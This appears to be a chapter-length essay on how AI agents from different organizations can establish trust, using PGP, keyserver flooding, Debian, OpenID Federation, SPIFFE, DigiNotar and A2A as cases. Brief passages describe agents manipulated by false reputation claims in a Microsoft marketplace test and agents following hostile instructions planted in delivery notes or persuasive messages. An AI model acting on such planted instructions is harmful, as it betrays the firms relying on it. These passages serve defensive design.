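Users published their keys and signatures on public keyservers, so researchers could study the whole network. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a snapshot from December 2009 containing about 2.7 million keys. Most had no signatures linking them to anyone else. About 12% of the keys in the snapshot (325,410) were neither expired nor revoked and had given or received a valid signature.

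Even the keys with signatures did not form a single network. The largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other had about 45,000 keys, which was 14% of the keys with signatures and under 2% of all the keys on the servers. Its members could also find chains to about 92,000 keys outside the group. The web of trust was of little use to most other users, although exchanging signatures with one member would have connected them to the group.

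Inside the group, the average distance between two keys was 6.07 steps, more than GnuPG's limit of five. Three quarters of the keys could reach at most about 3,300 others within three steps, or 7% of the group, and at most about 30,500 within five. The best-placed key could reach 40,100, so even its owner had no acceptable path to nearly 5,000 members.

Most keys in the group had received only one or two signatures. The average was 9.29, but a few very active signers accounted for much of that. About a third of the keys had signed fewer than three others. A key with two signatures can't satisfy the rule of three marginal introducers, so its owner needs a signature from somebody the other person fully trusts. Three organizations helped by signing keys in bulk. One of them, the German publisher Heise, had signed 23,813 keys, though only 2,578 of those belonged to the largest group.

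Ulrich and colleagues then tested how well the group stayed connected as they removed keys. Halving its size took about 14,000 removals when they chose keys at random and about 5,000 when they removed the best-connected keys first. Removing the 240 best-connected keys still left a group of 40,000, and removing the three bulk signers left 42,455 keys connected. Expired keys and closed organizations were therefore not much of a threat to the web.

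None of this measures safety. Introducer ratings are private, so the researchers could see who had signed which key but not who trusted whom, and they describe their results as upper bounds. A path of five steps runs through four introducers, and under the classic rule it is useful only if the user has rated all four. Fifteen years before the snapshot, Finney concluded in *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions* (1994) that the web reaches only the people you know and the people they know. On that view, a typical user could reach far fewer than 30,500 keys.

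The removal test is similarly limited because it simulates keys that disappear, whereas an attacker would rather keep a well-connected key in place and use it to sign false ones. The alternative routes that keep the network connected when a key expires also give a bad signature more ways to reach people. Likewise, a dense map of which agents have worked together shows a buyer that many introductions are possible, but not that anyone made them carefully.

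### The flooding attack of 2019

The keyservers let anyone add a signature to anyone's key. In June 2019, somebody used this to attack several well-known members of the PGP community. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a Debian developer, found about 55,000 bogus signatures on his own certificate, which had grown to 17 MiB. *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* (Gillmor, 2019) reported that GnuPG could no longer import the certificate from the keyservers in ordinary use. If a user already had it, checking one signed tag (a label for a particular version of a program's source code) took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations*, a guide first posted to the Tor project's mailing list, counted 149,113 signatures on the key of another victim, GnuPG contributor Robert J. Hansen, and 101,023 on Zimmermann's.

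The attack did not require anyone to believe these signatures. GnuPG's rule would have given them no weight, since they came from keys that no user had rated. But the program still had to store and sort them, which it did slowly. The guide attributes the slowness to lookups whose running time grew with the square of the number of signatures, so ten times as many signatures took about a hundred times as long.

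The signatures were hard to remove because the servers ran software called SKS, which never deletes anything and continually copies whatever one server has to all the others. If a single operator had deleted Gillmor's 55,000 signatures, the neighboring servers would have sent them back. Gillmor explains that the synchronization assumes every server applies the same filters, so the operators would all have had to change theirs together. The design preserved the spam, but it was meant to protect users. Revocations are also additions to a key, so keeping everything makes it hard for an attacker to hide the news that a key has been stolen.

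GnuPG's developers responded within weeks with version 2.2.17, which ignores other people's signatures on keys it receives from keyservers unless the user restores the old behavior. In a note accompanying the change, reproduced in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)* (2019), lead developer Werner Koch acknowledged that keyservers would no longer be usable for getting keys for the web of trust. Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, relied on such signatures to check its software packages, and Schwartz (2019), in *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, reported that the new version broke its package manager. Arch reversed the change in its own copy of GnuPG.

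A new, stricter keyserver launched that same month. It distributes a name and email address only after the owner has confirmed the address. By default it leaves out signatures made by other people, though it now includes those that the key's owner has explicitly approved. This stops strangers from attaching anything to a key, but users can no longer collect introductions simply by downloading keys. The draft standard *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores* (Gillmor, 2023), however, still describes many servers that let any third party add a signature with any content to any certificate.

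### Why it failed

The flooding was an infrastructure failure that came at the end of a long decline, after other things had already gone wrong.

The web of trust was a lot of work. Users had to check keys, sign them, send the signatures back and rate every introducer by hand, often before needing any of them. According to the GnuPG manual, which cites anecdotal evidence, even security-conscious people rarely do this thoroughly. Most accept the first key they see for a person and worry only if it changes.

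Users also had little reason to be careful. Signing takes the signer time and mainly helps other people, and the signer loses nothing if the signature turns out to be wrong. Finney complained in 1994 that people often signed after a glance at a stranger's driver's license. He expected people to collect long lists of signatures in the hope that a correspondent would know one of the names. At Debian's 2006 conference, a well-known developer tested how carefully others checked by presenting an official-looking identity document from a state that did not exist. More than 150 people were checking each other's papers at events of this kind, and everyone could assume that somebody else had looked closely.

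GnuPG's settings made this slightly worse. Signers can record how carefully they checked a key. By default, GnuPG ignores a signature if the signer admits to having done no verification, but counts it if the signer makes no claim, which is also the default when signing. An agent protocol could easily repeat this mistake. If the supplier's agent can introduce a carrier without saying what the supplier checked, a carrier introduced with an honest "we have never used them before" will be at a disadvantage to one introduced without comment.

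The trust rule held up better. It let users choose their own introducers, and the flood of signatures did not make anyone's program accept a false key. Its main limitation was how few keys signatures could validate. Finney saw three poor choices: trust a hierarchy of authorities, have one signer validate huge numbers of keys, or accept the limit. PGP accepted it. That disappointed people who wanted to write securely to any stranger on the internet, but it isn't a problem for a manufacturer with sixty suppliers.

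### Debian's smaller web

Volunteers around the world build and maintain Debian, a free operating system. The project's members sign the software they upload, which then runs on a very large number of computers, so the project needs to know who owns each key. A small team decides which members' keys go into the project's official collection, called the keyring.

Debian requires applicants to have a sufficiently strong key signed by at least two existing members, or by one if they want the more limited status of Debian Maintainer (*Key consistency checks*, 2026). The applicant whose recent application is tracked on that page had one signature, from a member who had checked the key. A volunteer at Debian's Front Desk approved this requirement for the applicant in February 2026, and the key appears among the additions the following month in Bícha (2026), in *[ubuntu/resolute-proposed] debian-keyring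 2026.03.25 (Accepted)*.

The two signatures only establish identity. Before an applicant can upload software, the project assesses them separately and a person adds their key to the keyring. The team can also remove keys. In January 2015 it removed keys that had become too short to be safe, which cut off 252 developers until they supplied new ones. Nobody had the authority to do that on the public web of trust, where each user would have had to notice the weak keys and stop relying on them.

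Debian has had to relax its rules on meeting in person. During the pandemic, Zini (2020) asked fellow members what signing policies they could accept that did not involve travel. By November, Debian had introduced key endorsements, which let several members vouch for a key as an alternative to signing it. The number of endorsements an applicant needs depends on their age and type. Members still prefer signatures, but the instructions to members in Debian's *README* acknowledge that distance and money often make meetings impossible.

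The keyring is in regular use, and Debian lists new releases every month from March to June 2026. It needs constant repair because older signatures can become insecure. In the 2009 snapshot, 89% of the signatures in the largest group used SHA-1, a method of condensing data that security engineers have since abandoned as too weak. In March 2025, a developer reported on Debian's mailing list (2025) that some members' certificates still had SHA-1 problems. These became visible again when an improvement to dupload, a program for uploading packages, removed old code that had been ignoring certain verification failures.

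Debian is the best evidence that introductions can work at some scale, but its members share a purpose, and someone is in charge of its keyring. In a message quoted in *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org* (Ryabitsev, 2019), Teemu Likonen argued that webs of trust generally work only in tight communities whose members can really verify each other's keys. The remaining uses that Hansen (2026) lists in *Questions about web of trust, new keys* are even more centralized. Hansen thinks the most common use is a company signing all its employees' keys with one of its own, and also mentions software projects that sign each release's key with a master key. In both cases users rely on one introducer they already have good reason to accept. A buyer and its regular suppliers could manage a keyring like Debian's, but a list of every agent on the internet would be much more like the public keyservers.

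### One attacker with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many different ones. This threatens any system that counts opinions, because new identities are usually very easy to create. The threat is particularly serious with agents, since one person can run a great many of them, as on Moltbook.

Suppose a public directory ranks warehouses by their average rating out of five. An honest warehouse has an average of 4.6, and a dishonest one has 10 genuine ratings that average 2.0. If the dishonest warehouse's owner creates n fake customers who each give it five stars, its average becomes (20 + 5n)/(10 + n), so 66 fake customers are enough to raise it above 4.6. Software that can open accounts automatically might do this in a few minutes.

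The same 66 identities achieve nothing against GnuPG's rule. Ulrich and colleagues consider an attacker, Mallory, who creates a false key in Bob's name and signs it with many invented identities. Alice's program counts their signatures only if she has rated them by hand as introducers. She is unlikely to do this for strangers, so the researchers considered the attack improbable. The same is true of ratings in subjective logic, where any number of ratings from strangers leaves the buyer as uncertain as before.

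This protection disappears if a program, rather than a person, sets the ratings without supervision. A buyer's agent might raise any firm to marginal trust after a few successful deliveries. An attacker would then need only three invented firms that had each made a few real deliveries, which might cost little compared with a truckload of valves. Trust signatures carry a similar risk. If the buyer lets the supplier appoint further introducers, one careless appointment can admit as many false identities as the new introducer chooses to sign.

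Local ratings also shut out honest newcomers. A warehouse that opened last month has no introducers whom the buyer has rated, so the buyer can't tell it from one of the 66 fakes. It can still get started if the supplier guarantees its work, or if the buyer tries it on a job where a failure would do little harm.

### Ratings that follow an agent between organizations

Many designers would like an agent's reputation to follow it across organizations, so that the carrier's good work for the supplier counts with the buyer too. PGP separates public signatures from private ratings of introducers, much as *Intelligent AI Delegation* separates reputation from trust.

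ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registries of agents' identities and of feedback from their clients. The draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate an agent's reputation, so buyers who request a summary of feedback name the clients whose feedback should count. This is the right lesson to take from PGP, but buyers still have to find reviewers they know, as PGP's users did.

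Unlike a PGP signature, a rating can be negative. The new keyserver could safely let owners approve the signatures on their keys, because a missing signature harms no one else. If the carrier's agent could approve the ratings it received, it would keep the praise and drop the complaints. If anyone could add a rating, competitors could flood the carrier's record with false complaints, or just with too much data, as happened to Gillmor. A directory could instead accept a rating only from a party to a recorded transaction, and limit each transaction to one rating of a fixed size. That would prevent flooding and make fake praise more expensive, but two colluding firms could still trade in order to rate each other.

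Public ratings also bring back the social pressure that Zimmermann wanted to avoid. The supplier may depend on the carrier for space in December, so it has good reason to publish a five-star rating whatever it thinks. If the buyer asks the supplier privately, the answer is likely to be more candid, and the buyer can ask questions specific to its task, such as whether the carrier's agent has ever passed on a gate code.

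A PGP key belonged to a person, whose habits change slowly, but the carrier can replace its agent's language model overnight and keep the same key, name and score. Two years of good ratings would then describe software that no longer runs. A useful rating would include a date and the version of the agent that earned it, and the buyer would give less weight to ratings of older versions. The buyer often can't learn which model the carrier uses, so it would have to rely on the carrier to report the change.

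In November 2025, Microsoft researchers tested how agents respond to false claims of good reputation. They used a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, where customers' agents chose among businesses' agents. Some businesses falsely claimed to have won awards or satisfied large numbers of customers. They could write these claims into their own descriptions, so they didn't need to corrupt a rating system. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the manipulation the researchers tried, but two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, paid more to the businesses that lied. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, though a trading partner may well run a small, cheap one.

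The buyer can avoid that failure by having ordinary software look up the carrier's record, under the carrier's key, and pass on only ratings from introducers on the buyer's own list. The buyer's agent can read the list and suggest additions, but a person should approve each one. If the agent could edit the list, a stranger might become an introducer just by sending it a persuasive message.

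## Joining a federation and limiting what membership grants

A list of approved introducers is useful when the buyer already knows firms that know the newcomer. But carriers and warehouses can change with every load, and an agent that asks for a slot may belong to a company that nobody on the list has dealt with. Organizations in a federation accept each other's identities under shared rules, so the buyer can instead check whether the carrier is a member.

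Universities have worked this way for years. A chemist who wants to read an online journal picks her university from a list, and the journal sends her browser to the university's login page. The university checks her password and sends back a signed statement, perhaps only that she is a member of staff. The journal checks the signature and opens the article without receiving her password. The university is the identity provider and the journal is the service provider. Software can log in similarly, as when a carrier's identity system gives its agent a signed credential and the buyer's dock scheduling system checks it against the carrier's published keys.

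The journal still needs to know which keys belong to the university and why it should believe what the university signs. In a pairwise federation, the two settle this between themselves, as does every other pair. In a federation with a shared authority, both trust a third party, called the trust anchor, to vouch for members' keys. The OpenID Foundation presents the shared authority as a way for organizations to verify one another without an agreement between every pair.

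A pairwise arrangement suits the buyer and its supplier, who have a contract and expect to trade for years. The shared authority is more useful for the carrier and the warehouse, which the buyer may deal with only once. However, the buyer then has to rely on the authority's checks and security.

### A trust chain, statement by statement

OpenID Federation is a standard for the shared kind. According to *The Journey to OpenID Federation 1.0 is Complete* (2026), it began in 2016, when Lucy Lynch challenged the engineer Roland Hedberg to bring eduGAIN, the worldwide federation of universities, into a newer login protocol. The final version 1.0 appeared in February 2026, and version 1.1, which contains the parts that don't depend on a particular login protocol, followed in May. Version 1.1 adds no new functions, but organizations can use it with any application protocol (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues,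 *OpenID Federation 1.1*, 2026), which could include one for agents.

Suppose freight companies set up a federation. A warehousing association joins it, and the warehouse company joins the association. When the warehouse's agent contacts the buyer's agent, the buyer's software assembles five signed statements.

| Signed by | About | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse's agent | Itself | Its keys, its role and the name of the body above it |
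| Warehouse company | Its agent | Confirmation of the agent's keys |
| Association | Warehouse company | Confirmation of the company's keys, and any limits |
| Federation | Association | Confirmation of the association's keys, and any limits |
| Federation | Itself | The trust anchor's own keys |

The company and the association are intermediates, because they stand between the agent and the trust anchor. The buyer's software already holds the anchor's public key, which it must have obtained by some secure route outside the protocol. It then proceeds as follows:

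1. It fetches the agent's statement about itself from a standard address and reads which body is above the agent.
2. It asks that body for its statement about the agent, and repeats this one level higher each time until it reaches an anchor it accepts. It ignores paths that end at an anchor it doesn't know.
3. It checks that every statement has a past issue date and a future expiry date.
4. It checks that the issuer of each statement is the subject of the next one up, and that the next one lists the key that signed it.
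5. It checks the last statement against the anchor's key that it already holds.
6. It combines the policies that the higher bodies have set, and applies their limits.

An impostor can write a correctly formed statement about itself that gives the warehouse's name and the impostor's own key. That statement fails at the fourth step unless the warehouse company has signed another statement listing that key.

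The chain expires as soon as any statement in it does. In one of the specification's examples, a Norwegian federation's statement about a university is valid for a week. Hedberg and colleagues define no way to revoke a statement early because they expect members to recheck chains often. A federation may add its own revocation process. If the freight federation expelled the warehouse an hour after the buyer fetched a week-long chain, and the buyer didn't recheck until the chain expired, the buyer would keep accepting the agent for nearly seven days.

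A valid chain shows that the agent belongs to the federation and that nobody has altered what it published about itself. Hedberg and colleagues note that people also use "trust" to mean confidence based on past performance or security certifications, which they place largely outside the standard's scope. They also recommend that companies use dedicated systems for checks on legal entities, such as anti-money-laundering checks. The federation therefore doesn't replace the vetting the buyer did before approving the supplier.

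The chain also follows the federation's structure rather than the order's, so neither the supplier nor the carrier signs anything in it. This is an advantage over introductions because the buyer can identify the warehouse without relying on the supplier's judgment of carriers or the carrier's judgment of warehouses. But the buyer still needs confirmation, through the supplier, that the carrier hired this warehouse for this load.

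### What the federation can limit

Each body in the chain can restrict the members below it. A path-length limit caps the number of intermediates between that body and the agent at the end of the chain. With a limit of zero, the body vouches only for its immediate members. Naming constraints restrict the internet names that lower members may use, through a list of permitted names and a list of excluded ones. A name on both lists is excluded.

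Entity-type constraints limit the roles members may play. The freight federation might let the association admit software that requests services but not identity providers, which could vouch for their own users. If the warehouse's agent also declared itself an identity provider, the buyer's software would delete that role before using the statement.

The verifier applies each body's constraints separately, so a lower body cannot loosen what a higher one has set. If the federation allows two intermediates and the association's statement allows five, a chain with three intermediates between the federation and the agent still fails.

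A metadata policy governs how members configure their software. Suppose the federation lets agents prove their identity with either a signed token or a certificate, and the association accepts only the certificate. The verifier allows only methods on both lists, so the warehouse's agent must use a certificate. If the association accepted only a third method, the lists wouldn't overlap, and every chain through the association in which that policy applied would be invalid. Some policies add things, such as a help desk's address to a member's list of contacts, but an intermediate can't use them to escape a restriction set above it.

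The standard also allows for trust marks, which are signed statements that a member meets a particular set of requirements. A freight federation could have one for firms that store gate codes securely. The mark's owner can sign a separate statement authorizing another body to check members and issue the mark. The verifier then checks both the mark and the authorization. Hedberg and colleagues compare this to vehicle inspections, where a government sets the requirements and private garages test the cars.

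Trust marks are the closest thing in the standard to the evidence of good conduct that the buyer wants, but their value depends on who issued them. The trust anchor publishes a list of approved issuers for each type of mark, and if the list is empty, anyone may issue that type. A federation can also let members sign marks for themselves, and a mark with no expiry date stays valid indefinitely unless the verifier checks its status with the issuer. A rule letting the buyer's agent give gate codes to "members with a trust mark" would therefore be much too loose. The rule should name the mark and its acceptable issuers, and require a recent status check.

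### A chain that passes and one that fails

Suppose the federation's statement about the association sets a path-length limit of two. The chain passes because it has two intermediates, the association and the warehouse company, between the federation and the warehouse's agent.

In December the warehouse fills up, and the company rents space from an overflow firm that has its own agent. The warehouse company signs a statement about the overflow firm, and the overflow firm signs one about its agent. Although every signature is genuine and every date is current, the buyer's software must reject the chain because it now has three intermediates: the association, the warehouse company and the overflow firm. The federation has declined in advance to vouch for its members' subcontractors, without knowing who they are.

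The warehouse company could get around this by signing a statement directly about the overflow firm's agent, as if the agent were its own, which would leave only two intermediates. The association can make this harder with a naming constraint that limits everything below the warehouse company to that company's own internet domain. The overflow firm's agent would then fail again because it uses the overflow firm's domain.

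Even so, the warehouse company could give the agent a name in its own domain, and the chain would pass validation, because no constraint can test whether a different firm runs the agent. But the warehouse company would have presented the agent as its own, so the federation would know which member to hold responsible if the agent misbehaved.

Some members have more than one path to the anchor. If the warehouse company belonged to two associations with different policies, the buyer's software could build two valid chains that give different results. Hedberg and colleagues suggest preferring the shorter chain as one simple rule, but leave the choice to the verifier. The stricter chain is better for a buyer, since the shorter one may well have fewer rules.

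### Two designs that keep trust close

SPIFFE, an open standard for giving identities to software, has organizations set up trust one pair at a time. Each trust domain publishes a bundle, a file of the public keys that verify its credentials. To accept the supplier's agents, an administrator at the buyer enters the name of the supplier's domain, the address of its bundle and the method for authenticating that address. The relationship is one-way, so the supplier must do the same before it can verify the buyer's agents. To end the relationship, the buyer deletes its copy of the supplier's bundle and makes sure all its systems do too.

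The buyer has no bundle for the carrier's domain, so it can't verify the carrier's credentials even if the supplier accepts them. The standard covers authentication but not permissions, so the buyer decides separately what a verified agent from the supplier may do.

The SPIFFE standard forbids merging key bundles from different domains. If the buyer's software pooled the supplier's and the carrier's keys and accepted any credential that matched one of them, the carrier could sign a credential in the supplier's name. The verifier must check each credential only against the bundle of the domain named in it.

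For a similar reason, the administrator must enter the domain's name and may not let the software derive it from the web address. In the standard's example, a web hosting company called MyPage lets its customer Alice publish files under MyPage's internet name. Another customer, Bob, fetches Alice's bundle from there. If Bob's software took the domain's name from the web address, it would file Alice's keys under MyPage, and Alice could then impersonate the company.

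A buyer can have a direct relationship with every firm in its configuration and still depend on one of them to identify another. For example, it may fetch the carrier's bundle from a server in the supplier's domain, and authenticate that server with keys it fetched from yet another domain. SPIFFE permits this but generally discourages long chains, because an attacker who compromises one domain can supply false keys for the next. The buyer can avoid this dependence by fetching each domain's keys from that domain.

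Microsoft's Active Directory, which many companies use to manage their users and computers, sets the trust boundary around groups of domains called forests. All the domains in a forest automatically trust each other, and this trust is transitive. Administrators can also link two forests with a forest trust, which, according to Microsoft's *Create trust relationships*, in effect links every domain in one forest with every domain in the other. If the buyer's forest has three domains and the supplier's has four, a single forest trust in effect links twelve pairs of domains.

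A forest trust in Active Directory does not extend to a third forest. In the example in Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory*, Forest 1 has a forest trust with Forest 2, and Forest 2 has one with Forest 3. Users in Forest 1 can reach resources in Forest 2 if the resources' own permissions allow it, but they can't reach anything in Forest 3. To share resources between Forest 1 and Forest 3, their administrators have to create a third trust.

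This resembles how people often think about a trading partner. A buyer deals with a supplier as a whole, including its subsidiaries, but not with the supplier's other partners. But the supplier decides what its own forest contains. Any new domain it creates automatically joins the forest's internal trust, so the buyer's decision to trust the supplier can come to cover parts of the business that didn't exist at the time. A boundary also may not work as documented. Clark, a researcher at the security company Semperis, demonstrated that another type of Active Directory trust, which Microsoft describes as non-transitive, let users authenticate beyond the two domains it was supposed to connect.

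### Finding an agent's keys without trusting it

Both designs assume that an administrator set up the relationship beforehand. An agent that meets unfamiliar agents needs a way to get their keys on the spot. The *DAWN problem statement* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, reports that agents have no standard way even to discover each other across organizations and depend on private directories or manual configuration.

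*WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes a way to fetch the keys. WIMSE is the task force's working group on identities for software that runs across several systems, but the July draft is the two engineers' own submission, not an agreed standard. The verifier takes the trust domain's name from the credential and looks for a short document at a fixed address under that name. It checks that the document names the same domain, then follows the document's link to the domain's keys. If the lookup fails for a name such as "prod.example.com", the verifier must not try "example.com" instead, because whoever runs the parent domain might not be entitled to answer.

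Under the heading "Discovery Is Not Trust", Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho state that a successful lookup proves only that whoever controls the domain's name published the keys. The verifier must decide separately whether to accept the domain's credentials, for example with a list of approved domains, and must not treat the published keys as permission. An administrator's settings also take precedence, so if the buyer has configured the supplier's keys by hand, its software must not replace them with keys it finds online.

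The buyer's agent could use this to verify a request from an unknown carrier's agent and then hold the request until the supplier confirmed the booking. A protocol that combined the two steps would let anyone with an internet domain pass verification and, unless someone had written a further rule, get their request approved as well.

The proposal relies on the certificates that secure ordinary websites, and attackers have obtained fraudulent ones before. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho acknowledge that an attacker with a fraudulent certificate for the carrier's domain could publish false keys and impersonate all of the carrier's agents, at least to verifiers that learn its keys this way.

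### When the authority itself fails

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates web browsers accepted. In June 2011 an attacker broke into its network and by July was issuing certificates in other organizations' names. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated for the Dutch government, identified 531 false certificates. One was for Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

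DigiNotar noticed false certificates on July 19, about a month after the break-in, and revoked those it found. It missed the Google certificate and did not warn the public. At the end of August, about seven weeks after that certificate was issued, an Iranian user complained on a Google forum that Chrome was showing a security warning for Gmail. Google had built a list of the keys it used into Chrome, so Chrome rejected the certificate that other browsers accepted.

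Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of accepted authorities. That also disabled its genuine certificates, including those on Dutch government websites. Microsoft briefly delayed its update in the Netherlands so that officials could replace those certificates. The government took over DigiNotar's operations, and the company went bankrupt in September. Google engineers later developed Certificate Transparency, public logs that website owners can check for certificates they never requested. Chrome has required new certificates to be logged this way since 2018.

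Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, but browsers let every authority they accepted vouch for every site, so this small Dutch company's failure exposed Gmail users in Iran. If browsers had enforced a naming constraint that limited DigiNotar to Dutch internet names, the Google certificate would have been useless. The freight federation can limit its own intermediates in the same way. If it allowed the warehousing association to vouch only for warehouses, an attacker who broke into the association could impersonate warehouses but not the buyer's bank.

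Fox-IT also found that all of DigiNotar's certificate servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator's stolen password gave access to all of them. This internal trust undid the separation between the company's certificate services, regardless of any limits set by outsiders.

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key to sign login tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the intrusion and linked the group to China. It found that the hackers had read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

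Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign logins for consumer accounts and should have retired it in 2021. But it had stopped replacing those keys after an outage, and the old one still worked. Microsoft kept separate keys for consumers and organizations, so this one should never have worked for government email, but the email software failed to check which group a key belonged to. The SPIFFE rule against pooling keys is meant to prevent this mistake, which Microsoft made between two of its own services.

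The intruders had access for at least six weeks. The State Department discovered them in mid-June, when a rule its staff had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on detailed logs that the department paid for and many of Microsoft's other customers didn't have. Microsoft blocked the key, corrected the check and made more of the logs available without extra charge. Later it moved its signing keys into dedicated hardware and automated their replacement. When the Board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

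A signature check could not have caught this intrusion, because the signatures were mathematically valid. Some victims of the 2020 SolarWinds attack had the same problem with their own login systems. Both cases here were discovered through records the authority did not control: Chrome's independent list of Google's keys and the State Department's own logs. A buyer that joins a federation should keep similar records. It can store the keys of its most important partners and hold any request that arrives under a new key until a person confirms the change. It can also log what each outside agent does and investigate if, for example, a carrier's agent with one booking suddenly asks about forty deliveries.

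Hedberg and colleagues took some account of such failures. They cite past compromises of website certificates as a reason that OpenID Federation signs its statements with separate keys, which members manage themselves. They also recommend that a federation publish its anchor's keys by a second, independent route so that members can compare the two copies. Neither precaution helps if an attacker steals the anchor's secret key, since the attacker could then sign statements for members that don't exist.

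### What universities accept from each other

eduGAIN is the best evidence that a federation can work across many organizations and countries. It connects national federations of universities and research institutes. GÉANT's *eduGAIN*, an anniversary article from the European research network organization that operates it, dates its launch to April 27, 2011, when the German and Spanish federations signed up. Canada and Brazil joined in 2012, and by 2026 it had 84 member federations. The most recent detailed figures are in GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (2026). At the end of 2025, eduGAIN listed 6,202 identity providers and 3,906 services.

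A student at a German university can therefore log in to a Canadian service even though the university and the service have no agreement with each other. The German federation vouches for the university, the Canadian federation vouches for the service, and eduGAIN distributes the descriptions of both. Trust in identity routinely passes through several organizations.

Members promise little. Each federation signs a declaration (eduGAIN, 2024) in which it agrees to publish technical descriptions of members that it has validated. According to slides from Internet2, which signed for the US federation, an organization has to follow only its own federation's rules, so the German university does not have to meet Canadian standards. eduGAIN also sets no rules for how members accept each other's descriptions, according to Internet2's early notes on the policy, so each service remains free to decide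 whom it lets in.

Members are also cautious about what they send. A university may confirm that somebody has logged in but withhold the person's name and email address, which a research service may need to create an account. GÉANT describes this as one of the biggest barriers services face. To reduce it, the community defined a category for research services with a legitimate need for such details. By the end of 2025, 463 services belonged to the category and 2,125 identity providers, about a third of the total, supported it. *Rethinking eduGAIN Trust*, a discussion document, argues that members need to trust each other more before they will release more details.

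Security cooperation varies too. In a test of the national federations' emergency contacts, 81 of 83 passed. But only 4,512 of 10,126 individual members (45%) had listed a security contact, and 1,418 identity providers (23%) had adopted the community's incident response framework. If someone steals a student's account and uses it at a foreign laboratory, the laboratory may have to go through two national federations to reach someone who can disable the account. GÉANT has run a central security team since 2023 to coordinate such cases.

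eduGAIN succeeded by asking its members to accept little from each other. They accept that a login is genuine, but each organization makes its own decisions about access and personal data. A freight federation could do the same. If it also wanted membership to guarantee careful driving and honest invoices, it would have to agree on standards for both and pay someone to check that members met them.

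eduGAIN is now testing OpenID Federation, because development has ended on SAML, the older technology it runs on. The newer login protocols are widely used but, as GÉANT explains, have no scalable way to establish trust. The pilot began in July 2025. Twelve member federations had joined by the end of the year, and six of them had registered trust anchors of their own.

### What changes when the members are agents

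A university can expect a student with a genuine login to behave fairly predictably. But the warehouse's agent can hold the right key, have a valid chain to the trust anchor and still follow a hostile instruction in a delivery note. The attackers at DigiNotar and Microsoft had to obtain the means to forge credentials. An attacker who can mislead a genuine agent doesn't need to forge anything, and the agent will still pass all the federation's checks.

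Expiry dates matter more for agents because agents act faster than people. A week is a reasonable lifetime for a statement about a university whose students log in a few times a day. An agent that makes one request a second could make 604,800 requests in that time. eduGAIN also relies on people for coordination. GÉANT's security team handled 41 tickets in 2025, including general questions about vulnerabilities and contacts. A freight federation for agents would need statements that last hours or minutes, and each member would need a way to block an agent immediately, without waiting for the federation to expel it.

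Membership alone doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, because the warehouse company can sign valid statements about as many agents as it likes. If the buyer limits outsiders to one slot request per hour, or counts recommendations for a carrier, it should do so per member company rather than per agent. The federation's records make this possible.

Attackers can exploit the process of checking a stranger's identity. Hedberg and colleagues describe an attacker that lists hundreds of fake superiors in its statement, so that the verifier sends a request to each one. Agents could generate such statements in bulk. The remedy is to limit how many superiors the verifier will look up. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho similarly recommend rate-limiting lookups for unknown domains.

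In federated login, the person who logs in is normally the one who uses the service. But an agent may hand its task to another agent. The second agent then needs its own authority, which a membership statement doesn't provide.

Universities also have little reason to deceive one another about who their students are, but companies in a freight federation compete for the same loads. An operator funded by membership fees may also be reluctant to turn applicants away or expel a large member. Before joining, the buyer should find out what the operator checks, how many members it has expelled and who pays if it vouches for a firm that doesn't exist. If the answers are poor, the buyer can still use the federation to look up keys, as in the WIMSE proposal, and keep its own list of the firms it will deal with.

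If the answers are good, membership might entitle an unknown carrier's agent to ask for an unloading slot. But the agent should get the gate code only after the supplier confirms, and the $600 handling charge should require the buyer's own approval.

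## Checking what the agent protocols verify

Whether the buyer's agent should accept a slot request from an unknown carrier depends partly on what its software can find out about the sender. Much of that information comes from A2A, which agents use to deal with each other, and MCP, which connects them to tools and data. Both specifications use "must" for binding rules, "should" for rules that allow exceptions for a good reason, and "may" for choices left to the developer. Two companies can therefore both comply with A2A while one checks far more than the other.

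### One exchange over A2A

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* calls it the first stable specification. MuleSoft was still building for it in November, when its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) listed 1.0.0 as the supported version.

In the valve order, the buyer's agent is the client and the supplier's agent is the server. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets these rules for their exchange:

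| Step | Required | Recommended or optional | Left to the implementer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent card | Server makes a card available | Client may find it at a fixed web address, in a catalog or in its own settings | Which catalogs to trust |
| Checking the signature | Client must not use expired or revoked keys | Server may sign the card; client should verify a signature before trusting it | Whose keys to accept |
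| Authenticating | Encrypted connection in production; server authenticates every request | Client should check the server's certificate | How the client gets its credentials |
| Sending a task | Server checks the client's permissions on every request | Server should limit how often clients can make requests | What each client may do |
| Receiving a result | Server returns only tasks the client may see | Server may send updates to an address the client supplies | Whether anyone signs the contents |

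The agent card is a short file that describes the agent and gives the address for sending it messages. According to specification.website, the required fields include a name, a description, a version and the agent's skills. The field for the organization that provides the agent is optional, so a card can meet the specification without naming anyone responsible for the agent.

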